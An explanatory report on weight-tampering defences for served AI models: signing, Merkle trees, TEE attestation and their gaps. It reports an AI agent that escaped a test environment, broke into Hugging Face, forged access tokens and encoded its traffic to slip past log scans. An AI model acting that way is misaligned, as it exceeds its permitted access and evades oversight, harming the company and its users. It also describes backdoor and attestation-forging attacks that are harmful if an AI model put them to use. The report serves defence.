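# Detecting and preventing changes to AI model weights during serving: existing tools and the missing standard

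## Model weights, the ways they can be altered, and the tools for checking them

The weights of an AI model are the numbers, usually billions of them, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Training produces the weights, which then stay fixed unless somebody changes them. Serving a model, also called inference, means running it to answer requests. The server uses the weights for every answer, so anyone who can alter them can change what the model does without changing the rest of the software.

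Weight tampering means changing or replacing a model's weights without the approval of the party relying on the model. People who download a model and openly modify it for their own use are not tampering, since they approve the change themselves. Existing tools address parts of the problem. A publisher can sign the files that hold the weights, some processors can report which software a server started, memory chips can correct certain errors on their own, and a customer can test the model's answers. No widely adopted standard combines these tools to check that the weights a server is currently using to answer requests are the approved ones.

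### The path from checkpoint to answer

Llama 3 70B, a language model from Meta, has about 70 billion weights. Each weight takes two bytes at half precision, so NVIDIA says the model needs about 140 GB of memory on the GPU, the processor that does most of a model's arithmetic. The publisher stores the weights in a set of files, called a checkpoint, and uploads them to a registry, a site where others download models. A serving company copies the checkpoint to a server's disk. When the server starts, a program typically reads the files into the memory of the CPU, the machine's main processor, then copies the weights to GPU memory, where they stay while the GPU computes answers.

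A checkpoint may pass through several teams before anyone serves it. Google's announcement of a software library for signing models describes one team that trains a large general model, another that fine-tunes it (trains it further for a narrower task) and another that builds it into an application. These teams are often in different companies and share the files through registries. An intruder who gets into a registry could replace a file, and everyone who downloaded it afterward would get the altered version. The possible changes Google lists range from slightly altered weights to program code hidden in the file format. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a July 2026 break-in at the company, which runs one of the largest registries. The company found no evidence of tampering with public models.

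A swapped file can look and behave much like the original. In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) report that editing 0.0005% of one small model's weights planted hidden behaviour in it. Across the small models they tested, general capabilities stayed within 1.7 percentage points of the originals. The largest had 3 billion weights, so the result doesn't show how the same edit would affect a model with 70 billion. It does show that normal benchmark scores are not evidence that a file is the right one.

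More people can reach the weights when they are on the server's disk. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in the Intel Labs paper *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, treat the storage system, the host machine's operating system and the hypervisor as untrusted. The hypervisor is the program that divides one physical machine among several virtual ones, and people who control it can usually read and write what the virtual machines store. These people include data centre administrators and outsiders who have stolen an administrator's credentials.

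The serving company could also change the weights, and it has a commercial motive. Quantisation, which stores weights at lower numerical precision, would shrink the 140 GB model to about 70 GB at eight bits per weight or 35 GB at four, so it would need fewer GPUs. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how providers could save money by serving a quantised version, or a smaller model from the same family, without telling customers. It also describes a more innocent case, in which a provider under heavy load sends requests to a less busy variant fine-tuned on other data. These substitutions involve no intruder, but the customer still receives output from weights they did not approve.

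It is hard to say how often this happens at established hosting companies. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) audited "shadow APIs", which are unofficial resellers of access to well-known models. It found that 11 of 24 endpoints failed a fingerprint check, a test that compares a model's answers with the known response patterns of candidate models. All 24 endpoints belonged to three resellers. The researchers decline to extend the failure rate to the other resellers they identified, and the audit gives no rate for established hosts.

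The weights stay in CPU memory only briefly before they are copied to the GPU. *InstantInfer*, a 2026 paper on faster start-up, describes the traditional procedure, in which the server reads the model's tensors (the arrays of numbers that make up the weights) one after another from disk into CPU memory and then copies each into GPU memory. While a tensor is in CPU memory, the host's operating system can change it unless hardware prevents it. Some servers don't use CPU memory for this step. *Breaking the Ice* (2026), a study of start-up delays in the open-source serving program vLLM, compares loading methods and includes two, Run:ai Model Streamer and CoreWeave Tensorizer, that put tensors directly into GPU memory. A server using either method would have no copy in CPU memory to check.

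The weights stay in GPU memory for as long as the server runs, so they are exposed longest at this stage. The machine in NVIDIA's example has 96 GB of GPU memory, too little for the 140 GB of weights, so a company would normally split the model over several GPUs. *RTP-LLM* (2026), which describes the serving software of the Chinese company Alibaba, explains that each GPU process loads only its assigned portion of the tensors. No single GPU then holds data that matches the publisher's files byte for byte, so a check at this stage needs reference values for the portions.

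Spoczynski and Melara name several ways to alter weights in GPU memory after a server has verified them. An attacker might exploit a memory-corruption bug, attach a malicious device that writes to memory directly, or misuse the operator's mechanism for updating the model. Another customer on the same GPU might alter the weights without write permission by using Rowhammer, a technique that disturbs memory cells by rapidly accessing their neighbours. The result is a bit flip, in which one stored bit changes from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. Its effect depends heavily on which bit flips. In the common 16-bit format, flipping the highest bit of the exponent turns a weight of 0.01 into about 655, while flipping the lowest bit changes it by less than 0.1%.

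The last stage is the computation, where the program that handles requests may use different weights even if the approved ones are intact in GPU memory. Cai and colleagues consider a provider that randomly sends some requests to the genuine model and the rest to a cheaper one. An inspector who examined the genuine copy would find it unaltered. To detect the substitution, the inspector would need evidence of which weights produced a particular answer.

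### Approved changes, tampering and faulty hardware

Operators often change weights for legitimate reasons. They install new versions, fine-tune models on their own data, quantise them to run on cheaper machines, and attach adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that modify a base model for one task. Some of these changes happen while the server is running. vLLM's documentation explains how to load an adapter through a web request once the operator has enabled the feature, and warns against using it in production outside an isolated, fully trusted environment. An attacker who can send that request could change the model's behaviour without editing the base weights.

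Whether one of these changes is tampering depends on whether it was approved, which cannot be determined from the bytes alone. An eight-bit version is an ordinary product if the provider lists it as eight-bit and the customer picks it, but a substitution if the provider sells it under the name of the full-precision model. A detector that only compares weights with one fixed reference would raise an alarm in both cases. Spoczynski and Melara observe that each fine-tuning or quantisation step requires a new measurement and a new signature, and they sketch a deployment with thousands of fine-tuned variants. Without a record of approved variants, a detector in that deployment would produce mostly false alarms.

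Hardware faults can also change weights by flipping bits in memory, with no attacker involved. An accidental flip and a deliberate one may look identical in the weights, but a fault calls for reloading the model and perhaps replacing a part, while tampering calls for finding out who got in and whether they still have access. A mismatch alone does not show which has occurred, but the number and position of the changed bits, the memory's error log and the record of approved updates can each help distinguish them.

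Changed weights are even harder to identify for a customer who sees only the model's answers. *API-TAIL* (2026), which proposes a test for substituted models, begins with the problem that honest providers serve the same model under different settings, such as how randomly it picks words or whether a default instruction is added to every conversation. These settings change the answers even when the weights are correct. Zhang and colleagues also distinguish between behaviour that differs from the official service and evidence that another model produced it, and they treat even a fingerprint match as supporting evidence rather than proof.

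### Digests, signatures and Merkle trees

Most checks on weights begin with a digest, a short fixed-length value that a cryptographic hash function computes from data. SHA-256, a common choice, returns 32 bytes whether the input is a sentence or a 140 GB model. Any change to the input changes the digest, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two different inputs with the same digest. Anyone who has the digest of the approved weights, called the reference digest, can therefore check a copy by computing its digest and comparing the two. The comparison does not show how large a change is, because one flipped bit and a completely different model both produce a mismatch.

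A digest also does not show who approved the data. An intruder who can replace a model on a website can usually replace the digest posted beside it. Model signatures address this by having the publisher sign the digests of the model's files with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly those digests. The OpenSSF Model Signing specification defines a common format for such signatures.

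*BadEngram* (2026), a paper about an attack on models with separate memory components, includes a small working example of checkpoint verification. The producer signs a manifest that lists the digest of every checkpoint file. Before loading, a program verifies the signature on the manifest, recomputes the digests and refuses to continue if a file is missing, added or altered. In a trial on a full production checkpoint, the program accepted the original, rejected the attacked version and identified the six tensors that the attack had modified. According to the paper, the check does not catch a model that was malicious when its producer signed it, a model signed by an attacker who has taken over the signing system, or a change made after verification.

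Another drawback of using one digest for a whole file is that checking any part of the file means reading all of it. Spoczynski and Melara estimate that computing SHA-256 over 100 GB on a CPU can take several minutes. A Merkle tree, a tree of digests with a single root value, lets a program check one small block without reading the rest of the file. Linux includes a version of this called dm-verity, which checks data as a program reads it from disk. The Linux kernel documentation's *dm-verity* page gives an example that uses blocks of 4,096 bytes and 128 digests per node, and the same sizes suit the 140 GB model.

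Dividing 140 billion bytes by 4,096 gives about 34.2 million blocks. The program computes a 32-byte digest for each. Since 128 digests of 32 bytes fill exactly 4,096 bytes, it can pack them into new blocks of the same size and hash those in turn, repeating the step until one block remains:

| Level | Number of 4,096-byte blocks |
|---|---:|
| Model data | 34,179,688 |
| Digests, level 1 | 267,029 |
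| Digests, level 2 | 2,087 |
| Digests, level 3 | 17 |
| Digests, level 4 | 1 |

The digest of that last block is the 32-byte root. The four levels of digests occupy 269,134 blocks, or 1.1 GB, which adds about 0.8% to the storage. Tinfoil (2026), a company that serves models inside secure hardware, measured the same overhead on real models. This percentage hardly varies with model size, because each level is 128 times smaller than the one below it. Tinfoil describes hashing in pairs in its introductory explanation, but its software puts 128 digests in a node, as in this example. Hashing in pairs would take 26 levels here and roughly double the extra storage.

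To check a single block, the program hashes it, compares the result with the digest stored in the level-1 block above, hashes that block, and continues upward to the root. It reads five blocks, about 20 KB, instead of all 140 GB. Altering one weight changes the digest of its block and every digest on the way up, so an attacker who also rewrites the stored tree still ends up with a different root. The check therefore depends on getting the correct root from a trusted source, since, in the words of the Linux kernel documentation, there is "no other authenticity beyond this point".

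### Trusted hardware and the check-to-use gap

A serving company could publish the correct root and then run something else, so a customer needs evidence from the server itself. The usual source is a trusted execution environment (TEE), a processor mode that isolates a program from the machine's operator. As the program starts, the processor computes a digest of the software and settings. It then signs a report of the result, called an attestation, with a key that the operator cannot extract. The customer checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates and compares the report's contents with the expected values. The customer can also supply a fresh random number for the report to include, which prevents the server from reusing an old report.

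Attestation describes what the machine started with. The serving program generally reads the weights from disk later, so an ordinary attestation does not cover them, as Tinfoil points out. The remedy, used by Tinfoil's Modelwrap tool, is to include the reference digest in the settings that the processor measures, along with code that loads only weights matching that digest. The TEE's isolation matters as much as the attestation report, and a TEE that covers only the CPU does not protect the copy of the weights in GPU memory.

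Signatures and attestation both leave an interval between verifying the weights and using them. Security engineers call this check-to-use gap "time of check to time of use". Tinfoil describes a malicious hypervisor that waits for the server to verify a signature, then alters the disk before the server reads the file again. Checking every disk read prevents this attack but, as Tinfoil says of its own tool, does not protect the weights once they are in GPU memory. A server may then answer requests for days using weights that nobody has checked since they were loaded.

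Newly signed evidence can contain an old measurement of the weights. The design in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) hashes the weights once at start-up and attaches the same digest to the evidence for every later answer. If the service starts on Monday, a customer who sends a query on Friday receives a new signature covering a new random number and Monday's digest. This is sound if the TEE has kept everyone else out of the memory since Monday, but the digest would not reveal a change to the weights if that protection had failed, because it is never recomputed.

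### Which tool observes which stage

Load-time checks, made before or while the server reads weights from disk, include signature verification and dm-verity. A run-time check reads weights already in memory while the model serves and compares their digests with reference values. This narrows the check-to-use gap to the interval between checks. Error-correcting code (ECC) works at the level of the memory chip, using extra stored bits to correct some bit flips and detect others. It does not stop an attacker who can change weights through normal memory writes, because the hardware computes matching extra bits for whatever value it receives. Output tests examine only the model's answers. One such test, the replay check, recomputes a sample of answers with trusted weights and compares the results.

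Some tools prevent altered weights from being used, while others only detect the change, and the difference can depend on a single setting. By default, dm-verity returns a read error when a block fails verification, so the altered weights never reach the serving program. With the option "ignore_corruption", it logs the mismatch but still delivers the block. Another option, "check_at_most_once", verifies each block only the first time it is read, so tampering while the system is running will go unnoticed, according to the kernel documentation. Isolation in a TEE is meant to prevent changes, and ECC repairs some of them. Run-time checks and output tests only detect changes, and the server may already have sent out answers from the altered weights by the time they do. An operator can limit the harm by having the alarm stop the server.

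The table shows what each tool can observe at each stage, assuming the operator has installed it correctly and the reference digest is genuine.

| Stage | Signature | Attestation | ECC | Run-time check | Output test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registry | Changes made after signing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing until someone serves the model |
| Server disk | Changes present at the moment of checking | The weights, if the measured settings include their digest and code that enforces it | Nothing | Nothing | Only effects on later answers |
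| CPU memory | Only if the program hashes the same copy that it passes on | The software that started, not later changes to memory | Some bit flips, where the memory has ECC | Changes to this copy, if the check reads it | Only effects on later answers |
| GPU memory | Nothing | The GPU's starting state, where the GPU supports it, not later changes to weights | Some bit flips, where ECC is switched on | Changes present when the check runs | Only effects on later answers |
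| Computation | Nothing | Which serving program started | Nothing about which model the program uses | Nothing about which copy produced an answer | Differences large enough to show in the sampled answers |

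## Signing a model and verifying it before loading

Before anyone can check a model's weights, someone has to state which weights are approved. The simplest way is to publish a checksum, a digest of each file, on a web page. This detects damaged downloads, as well as files altered on a mirror site if the attacker could not also change the digest. A checksum does not show who vouches for the file, and a company that runs fifty models needs fifty sets of digests from trustworthy sources. With signatures, the company needs to get each publisher's public key or account name only once and can use it to verify every later release.

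The Open Source Security Foundation published the OpenSSF Model Signing specification (OMS) in June 2025, about three months after releasing a library that signs and verifies models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens et al., 2025) describes a signature format for models of any size and file type.

### From files to a signed manifest

To sign a model, the program first computes a digest of each file with SHA-256 or a similar function. Hugging Face recommends splitting weights into files of about 20 GB, according to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025). A 140 GB model would arrive as seven weight files, plus a configuration file and a tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model reads. Hashing the files separately lets a machine process several at once. It also lets users check only the files they intend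 to load, which helps when a hub offers the same model in several formats. For very large files, the library can hash portions instead of the whole file.

The program then writes a manifest, a list that pairs each file's path with its digest. Signing this list, rather than each file, makes the signature cover the files as a set. With separate signatures, someone could combine the weights of one release with the configuration of another, and every signature would still be valid. Red Hat demonstrates verification of the whole set by signing a small IBM model and then deleting its configuration file. Verification fails, although the weights are unchanged.

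Next the program signs the manifest with the publisher's private key. It puts the manifest, the signature and the material needed for verification into one small file, separate from the model. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), explains that the signature is kept separate because storing it inside the model would mean adapting every model format, and the number of formats keeps growing.

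To verify the model, a user gives the program the model, the signature file and the key or identity they expect. The program checks the signature against that key or identity, then compares the files on disk with the manifest. The library has default settings for signing but none for verification, because only the user can decide whom to trust.

CoSAI would like publishers to sign other claims along with the digests, such as which data went into a model or how it scored on a benchmark. The format reserves space for these claims, but Maruseac and colleagues listed support for them as future work when they introduced it. A user therefore can't learn from a basic signature at what precision the weights are stored, or whether the publisher has since withdrawn them.

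### Keys, certificates and keyless signing

OMS lets the publisher choose the type of key. The simplest is a bare key, which needs no outside service and so suits a closed network. A bare key doesn't identify its owner, so each user has to learn who owns it some other way.

A certificate is a signed statement that a key belongs to a particular organisation. A certificate authority, either a public one or a company's own, signs it, and users who trust the authority can then accept any key it certifies. A publisher can also sign its own certificate, but then nobody else confirms the name, and Red Hat warns that many organisations' security policies discourage this.

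Signing with a bare key or an ordinary certificate depends on a private key that has to stay secret for as long as people rely on it. Anyone who obtains the key can sign altered models that pass every check. The library can use a key stored in a hardware device, which makes the key harder to copy.

Sigstore, an open-source signing project, avoids the long-lived key with what it calls keyless signing. The signer logs in with a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account, or an automated training job presents its own identity. Sigstore's certificate authority then issues a certificate for that identity. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the certificate is valid just long enough to sign one model. The signing program records the signature and certificate in a public log whose entries can't be deleted. It also stores proof of the entry with the signature, so users can verify the model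 long after the certificate has expired.

If an insider signs a model in the company's name, or a thief does so with an employee's login, the entry appears in the public log. The model would still pass verification until somebody noticed the entry, so Sigstore's announcement goes too far in claiming that the log prevents a rogue insider from releasing models as if the company had signed them. In the documentation for Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the developers ask signers to watch the log for their own identity. They were still building a tool to do that in October 2025.

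A public log also shows outsiders when a company signs a model. A company can avoid this by running a private Sigstore service, but then only people with access to it can spot a suspicious entry. Keyless signing seems the better choice for publishers of open-weight models, whose releases are public anyway. If the weights never leave the company, a certificate from its own certificate authority, with the signing key kept in hardware, is enough and doesn't depend on anyone outside.

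### Who signs and who checks

NVIDIA is the clearest example of adoption. It has signed every model it publishes in NGC, its model catalogue, since March 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. The catalogue shows a "Signed" badge on these models, and a command lists the models that have a signed version.

NVIDIA signs models just before publication, so its signature cannot reveal earlier changes. One of the company's own examples is the catalogue page for Meta's Llama 3.1. NVIDIA's signature can show that these files have not changed since NVIDIA signed them, but only a signature from Meta could show that they match what Meta released. CoSAI recommends signing at the end of training as well as at publication, because an insider could alter the model in between.

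NVIDIA's post doesn't give the number of signed models or the number of customers who verify them. The second number would be more useful, because a signature can stop an attack only if someone checks it.

The 2025 announcements describe plans for the large general hubs. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* that nothing on Kaggle or Hugging Face indicated whether an uploaded model matched what its developers had meant to release. Sigstore designed the library so that hubs could check a signature on upload and show the result on the model's page. Red Hat listed integration with Hugging Face as a future possibility. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped develop the specification, said Google was at the prototype stage. None of these announcements gives the share of models on any hub that are signed.

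Serving software could make verification automatic by refusing any model that lacks a valid signature from an approved publisher. CoSAI recommends such a rule, which it calls a deployment policy. The policy could also exclude models for other reasons, such as a file format that can carry program code. In April 2025 Red Hat asked readers to imagine a version in which Kubernetes, a common system for running software across many machines, would admit only validated models. The launch announcements don't mention any serving program that already refused unsigned models. The library was still labeled "Alpha" in October 2025, six months after its developers announced a first stable release, but maintainers set such labels by hand, so this one may have been out of date.

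### How signing fails

The most common failure is that nobody verifies the signature. NVIDIA's instructions require users to manually install the tool, download the model and its signature, fetch NVIDIA's public certificate, and run the verification command. The badge in the catalogue is not a substitute for this check, because an intruder who controlled the page could alter the file and leave the badge in place.

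Checking a signature carelessly can be nearly as bad as not checking it. Customers who follow NVIDIA's instructions download the certificate from the catalogue's own web address. If they download it each time, they rely on one site for the model, the signature and the certificate used to check them. They can avoid this by keeping the certificate from an earlier download or getting it by another route. The verification tool also needs protection, because an attacker could replace it with a version that approves everything. NVIDIA recommends checking the tool's installation package against a known SHA-256 digest, so in practice signature verification still depends partly on a checksum.

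CoSAI claims that signing "completely eliminates" the risk of a malicious or compromised hub altering a model.

Signing protects users from a compromised hub only if they require a signature from the right publisher. If their software accepts unsigned models, the hub can replace the weights and delete the signature without causing an error. The hub can also offer an old version with known faults, whose signature is still valid.

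Users may also accept the wrong identity, because anyone can sign any model. In Red Hat's demonstration, the demonstrator downloads IBM's model, signs it from a personal account and receives the message "Verification succeeded". The message is correct, because the demonstrator named that account as the expected signer. But a user who took the signer's address from an attacker's download page would see the same message for the attacker's copy. CoSAI therefore advises organisations to check the signer against their own list of trusted identities before they check the files.

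Verifying a model's signature doesn't protect users if an attacker has taken over the publisher's signing system. The agent that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 exploited a similar weakness in access tokens, the credentials that internal services accept as proof of identity. It found the key for signing tokens among the secrets stored in a computing cluster and used it to make valid tokens, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary of the company's technical report. Those tokens were unrelated to model signatures, but a model-signing key stored in the same way would have been just as easy to take. Keyless signing would leave no such key to find, but an intruder who controlled the training system could still request a certificate in that system's name.

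Signing also doesn't protect against weights that were already malicious when they were signed. The attack in *BadEngram* altered 32.8 million of a model's 176 billion weights, or 0.019%. The altered model complied with 47.8% of the harmful requests in one benchmark when the prompt contained a nonsense trigger phrase, compared with 0.9% without it. An operator who didn't know the phrase would probably have found nothing in testing. The paper's verifier detected the change without using the phrase, but only because the producer had signed the model before the attack.

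Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) argues more broadly that nobody can yet reliably detect such a backdoor by inspecting published weights. Semgrep sells security software and has an interest in the problem, but it acknowledges that there is no public evidence of deliberate poisoning in widely used open models. A signature would at least identify who had vouched for a poisoned model, which would help investigators.

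The *BadEngram* trial also shows why the manifest has to cover everything. The model has a separate memory table of about 51 billion values, which an operator can keep in ordinary memory outside the GPU. The attack changed six tensors that control how the model uses the table, but not the table itself, so checking only the table would have missed it. The verifier identified those six tensors. As of October 2025, OMS's library computed digests only for files and portions of files, so it could have traced the change only to a file or part of one. That is enough to reject the model, but less useful for working out what the attacker did.

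Verification also fails on approved variants that nobody has signed again. During the July investigation, Hugging Face used a quantised version of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, published by NVIDIA. Every weight file in a quantised version differs from the original, so a signature from Z.ai on its own files could not verify NVIDIA's. CoSAI, like Spoczynski and Melara, wants a new signature for each altered version. The user then has to trust both signers, and needs a signed link between the two versions to know that one came from the other. CoSAI places such chains of signatures at the second of its three maturity levels, above the basic signing that OMS now provides.

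Finally, the files can change after the check. CoSAI recommends verifying a model right after download and again just before loading it into memory. Even then, the verification tool and the serving program read the files separately, and someone who controls the disk can replace them between the two reads. Checking each block as the serving program reads it, as dm-verity does, prevents this. Neither method detects changes to the copy in memory, and *BadEngram* states that its verifier cannot detect changes made while the model is running.

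### What a hub can show after a break-in

An AI agent running on OpenAI models intruded into Hugging Face's systems from 9 to 13 July 2026. It had escaped from a test environment and was looking for solutions to the test's security challenges. In its first disclosure, on 16 July, Hugging Face reported "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets and hosted applications, whereas it said it had "verified" that the container images and software packages it builds and distributes itself were clean.

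The second finding is the stronger because, according to noze's summary, the published images and packages matched their expected digests. Hugging Face knew what those files should contain, so it could compare them. The check mattered because the agent had gained permission to write to the company's source code and had submitted a proposed change to probe the build system. The company's review found no unauthorised changes to the code. Dubach cautions in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the absence of an unauthorised package does not mean the intruder lacked the access to make one.

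Hugging Face later became more definite about models, stating in its 27 July technical report that the intrusion affected no customer-facing models (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*). The company did not explain in its 16 July disclosure how it checked them, and some of the ways a hub could reach that conclusion are much more convincing than others.

Logs are the weakest basis because they can be incomplete. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the agent's actions, partly from logs on an outside machine that the agent had used as its base. These are only the actions the company could recover, according to the extracts in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. The agent had also encoded its traffic, so a simple scan of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that investigators found after reproducing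 the encoding. At one point the agent held administrator rights over several internal clusters, which can be enough to delete logs or avoid logging altogether.

Comparing digests would provide better evidence. If a hub records the digest of every file at upload and stores the list where an intruder cannot alter it, the hub can rehash its models after a break-in and find any that changed. Outsiders would still have to trust the hub's list, though someone who had kept a model's digest from before 9 July could check that model independently.

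If a publisher had signed a model before the break-in, anyone could verify today's copy against the publisher's identity without trusting Hugging Face, even if the intruder had controlled all of its servers. With keyless signing, the log entry's timestamp would also show that the signature predated the intrusion. For unsigned models, the public depends largely on Hugging Face's own investigation, and noze noted that independent forensic confirmation was still missing after the July report. OpenAI (2026) did arrange an outside assessment by METR and Redwood Research, but it covered the agent's behaviour, not the state of the hub's files.

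The agent's aim makes tampering unlikely. The customer content it accessed was five datasets related to the challenges and their solutions, and altering other people's weights would not have helped it find more. This reasoning would not apply to an intruder trying to plant a backdoor.

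## Proving which weights a server has loaded

Checking a model against a signature requires the model's files. A customer who only sends requests to a server doesn't have those files and must trust the serving company to have checked them. Attestation by a TEE can replace some of that trust with evidence, but an ordinary attestation doesn't cover the weights.

### Why a launch measurement misses the weights

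The processor takes its measurement before the serving program reads the weights from disk, so two servers that run the same software with different models produce the same measurement.

An operator could avoid this by putting the weights inside the virtual machine's image, which the processor does measure. Tinfoil considered this for its own service but preferred to keep one image and attach different models to it, because most of the image is software that every model needs. With Modelwrap, the processor measures only the root of the weights' Merkle tree and the code that enforces it.

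### How Modelwrap ties weights to an attestation

Tinfoil described Modelwrap in February 2026 and updated the description in June. Modelwrap starts from one revision of a model on Hugging Face, identified by its commit hash. It downloads the files, checks them against Hugging Face's checksums and puts them in a fixed directory structure, so that anyone who repeats the process gets the same result. It then packs the files into a read-only disk image, because dm-verity can't protect data that changes, and computes the image's root hash.

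The operator passes the root to the Linux kernel on its command line, a string of settings the kernel reads as it starts. The processor measures this string, so a server started with a different root can't produce the expected attestation. The measurement has to cover the kernel too, or a server could produce the expected attestation while running a kernel that ignores the root.

The serving program, vLLM, then reads the weights while dm-verity checks each block against the root. This requires no changes to vLLM, so Tinfoil can run the public version instead of maintaining a modified one that outsiders would need to audit.

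The customer's software requests the attestation, verifies it and compares the root it contains with the expected root. Customers who use a public model can compute the expected root by running Modelwrap on the same commit. But this requires downloading the whole model, so most will probably rely on a root that someone else computed.

Modelwrap also works for weights that a company keeps private. The company builds the image itself and gives its users the root. Users can then confirm they are getting the same model they tested last month, but they can't learn anything else about it. To hide the weights from Tinfoil as well, the company can encrypt the disk and release the key only to a server with the right attestation.

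Tinfoil's own benchmarks cover three models between 549 MB and 554 GB. Apart from the 0.8% of extra storage, the method only adds time. An operator has to build the image only once for each version, which took just over four minutes for a 183 GB model and about 13 minutes for the largest. Loading is slower too, and it happens repeatedly. On fast drives, with none of the data cached in memory, reading the files took about 80% longer with verification. At that rate, a server that would otherwise need two minutes to read its weights would need a little over three and a half.

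Tinfoil calls this the worst case and plans to use improvements in Linux 6.19 that speed up such reads by roughly 35%. The delay hardly matters for a server that runs for weeks, but it matters more when an operator starts extra servers whenever traffic rises.

After loading, verification costs nothing, because dm-verity plays no part, and protects nothing, once the weights are in GPU memory.

Modelwrap's design has two other limits. First, it starts from Hugging Face's copy of a commit and checks the download against Hugging Face's own checksums, so if an intruder had altered both, Modelwrap would compute a valid root for the altered model. Second, its root covers a disk image, while a publisher's OMS signature covers the digests of separate files. The signature could expose the alteration, but somebody would have to build the image from the signed files to connect the signature to the root.

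The other limit is that dm-verity checks only what the server reads from the protected disk. If the operator has enabled vLLM's option for loading adapters through a web request, extra weights can arrive over the network unchecked. The attested settings therefore have to rule this out, and the customer has to know which settings to look for.

### Who vouches for what

Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues wrote *RFC 9334* (2023) for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. It names the parties to an attestation, and the table applies their main roles to Modelwrap.

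| Role | Task | In a Modelwrap deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about itself | Tinfoil's server |
| Endorser | Vouches that the attester can produce sound evidence | The chip maker |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the values to expect | Whoever computed the root from the public commit |
| Verifier | Compares the evidence with the expected values | The customer's client software |
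| Relying party | Decides what to do with the result | The customer |

An attestation can lose much of its value when one party holds several of these roles. If customers get both the expected root and the checking software from the serving company, the company is largely vouching for itself. A chip maker can vouch for its processor but doesn't know which weights a customer approved. The model's publisher, or an independent group that had rebuilt the image, would be a better source for the root.

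The architecture also allows different routes for the evidence. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the background-check model, the customer forwards the server's evidence to a verifier. In the passport model, the server sends its evidence to the verifier and then shows the result to any number of customers. This is less work for the customers, but they need to know how old the result is because the server may keep it for a while.

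RFC 9334 gives an example in which a manufacturer wants to keep a machine learning model secret from the people who buy its devices. The manufacturer is the relying party and releases the model only to a device that passes attestation. When a customer wants to know which weights a server uses, the customer is the relying party and needs evidence for a different purpose. The RFC is informational, not an internet standard, and leaves the format and meaning of the evidence to other specifications. Two serving companies could both follow it and still give their customers reports that no single program could compare, with only one of the reports covering the weights.

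### Adding the GPU

Newer NVIDIA GPUs have a confidential computing mode that extends a TEE's protection from the CPU to the GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that combines this mode with Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), Intel's TEE for virtual machines. The GPU starts in a confidential state, and the hardware encrypts the connection between CPU and GPU and, in a machine with several GPUs, the connections among them. According to the paper, this protects the weights throughout, including in GPU memory.

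The customer receives a report from TDX about the virtual machine and one from NVIDIA about the GPU. The GPU releases the keys for its encrypted session only after the attestation succeeds.

The GPU's report describes the GPU itself, which enters its confidential state before the server copies any weights to it, so the report does not identify the weights. The TDX report covers the weights only if the operator includes their root in the measured settings, as Modelwrap does. From both reports, a customer can infer that the server read approved weights from disk, sent them over an encrypted connection and stored them in memory that the operator can't reach, but nobody has hashed the copy in GPU memory to confirm this. Spoczynski and Melara propose computing this hash on the GPU, but they say current hardware can't attest to the result. They expect that attestation to come from TDX Connect,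 an Intel specification for a direct secure channel between a protected virtual machine and a GPU.

The customer also needs to know that the two reports come from the same machine. If the software only collects two valid reports, an operator could combine a genuine GPU report from one computer with a CPU report from another. Birkholz and colleagues call a system with parts like these a composite device, in which a lead attester collects evidence from the other parts and reports on how they fit together.

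### Attestation at Apple's scale

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which answers requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac, uses attestation for far more people. Apple builds the servers around its own chips and records the measurements of each software release in a public log. A user's device sends a request only to servers whose attested software appears in the log. As long as the attestation is sound, Apple can't secretly use unlisted software to handle one person's requests.

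Apple's users do not choose a model or compare a root, as Tinfoil customers can. Apple also makes the chips, the servers and the devices that do the checking, so it holds most of the roles in the table. The public log is the main outside check on it. Like any attestation, Apple's covers the weights only if the measurements include them or a digest of them.

### Attacks on TEEs

In 2025 and 2026 researchers repeatedly broke the TEEs in Intel and AMD server processors, and several attacks let them forge attestations. Some attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that the attacker inserts between the processor and a memory module.

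KU Leuven announced one of these, Battering RAM, in 2025. The researchers extracted sensitive information from protected servers with a device that cost less than 50 euros and only limited physical access to the motherboard. The attack worked only on DDR4, an older type of memory, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026).

Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, extended such attacks to DDR5, the memory in current servers. They needed control of the server's operating system and second-hand equipment that cost under $1,000. They extracted the key that an Intel processor uses to certify its attestations, from a machine that Intel's own checks rated as fully up to date. They could then use that key on a computer with no TEE protection to sign any TDX report. They also passed off an NVIDIA attestation from another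 computer as their own. In one test, they ran the front end of a language model service without any TEE, and it still passed NVIDIA's attestation check.

DDRop, a device that makes the processor keep using old data as if it were current, followed in September 2026. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) report in *DDRop* that its parts cost $159 and that an attacker who already controls the server's hypervisor and start-up firmware can install it in minutes. The attacker needs physical access only once and can do everything else in software. On TDX, the researchers gave their own virtual machine the launch measurement of a legitimate one, so a machine with a backdoor would pass attestation. The forgery works even in Intel's stronger memory protection mode.

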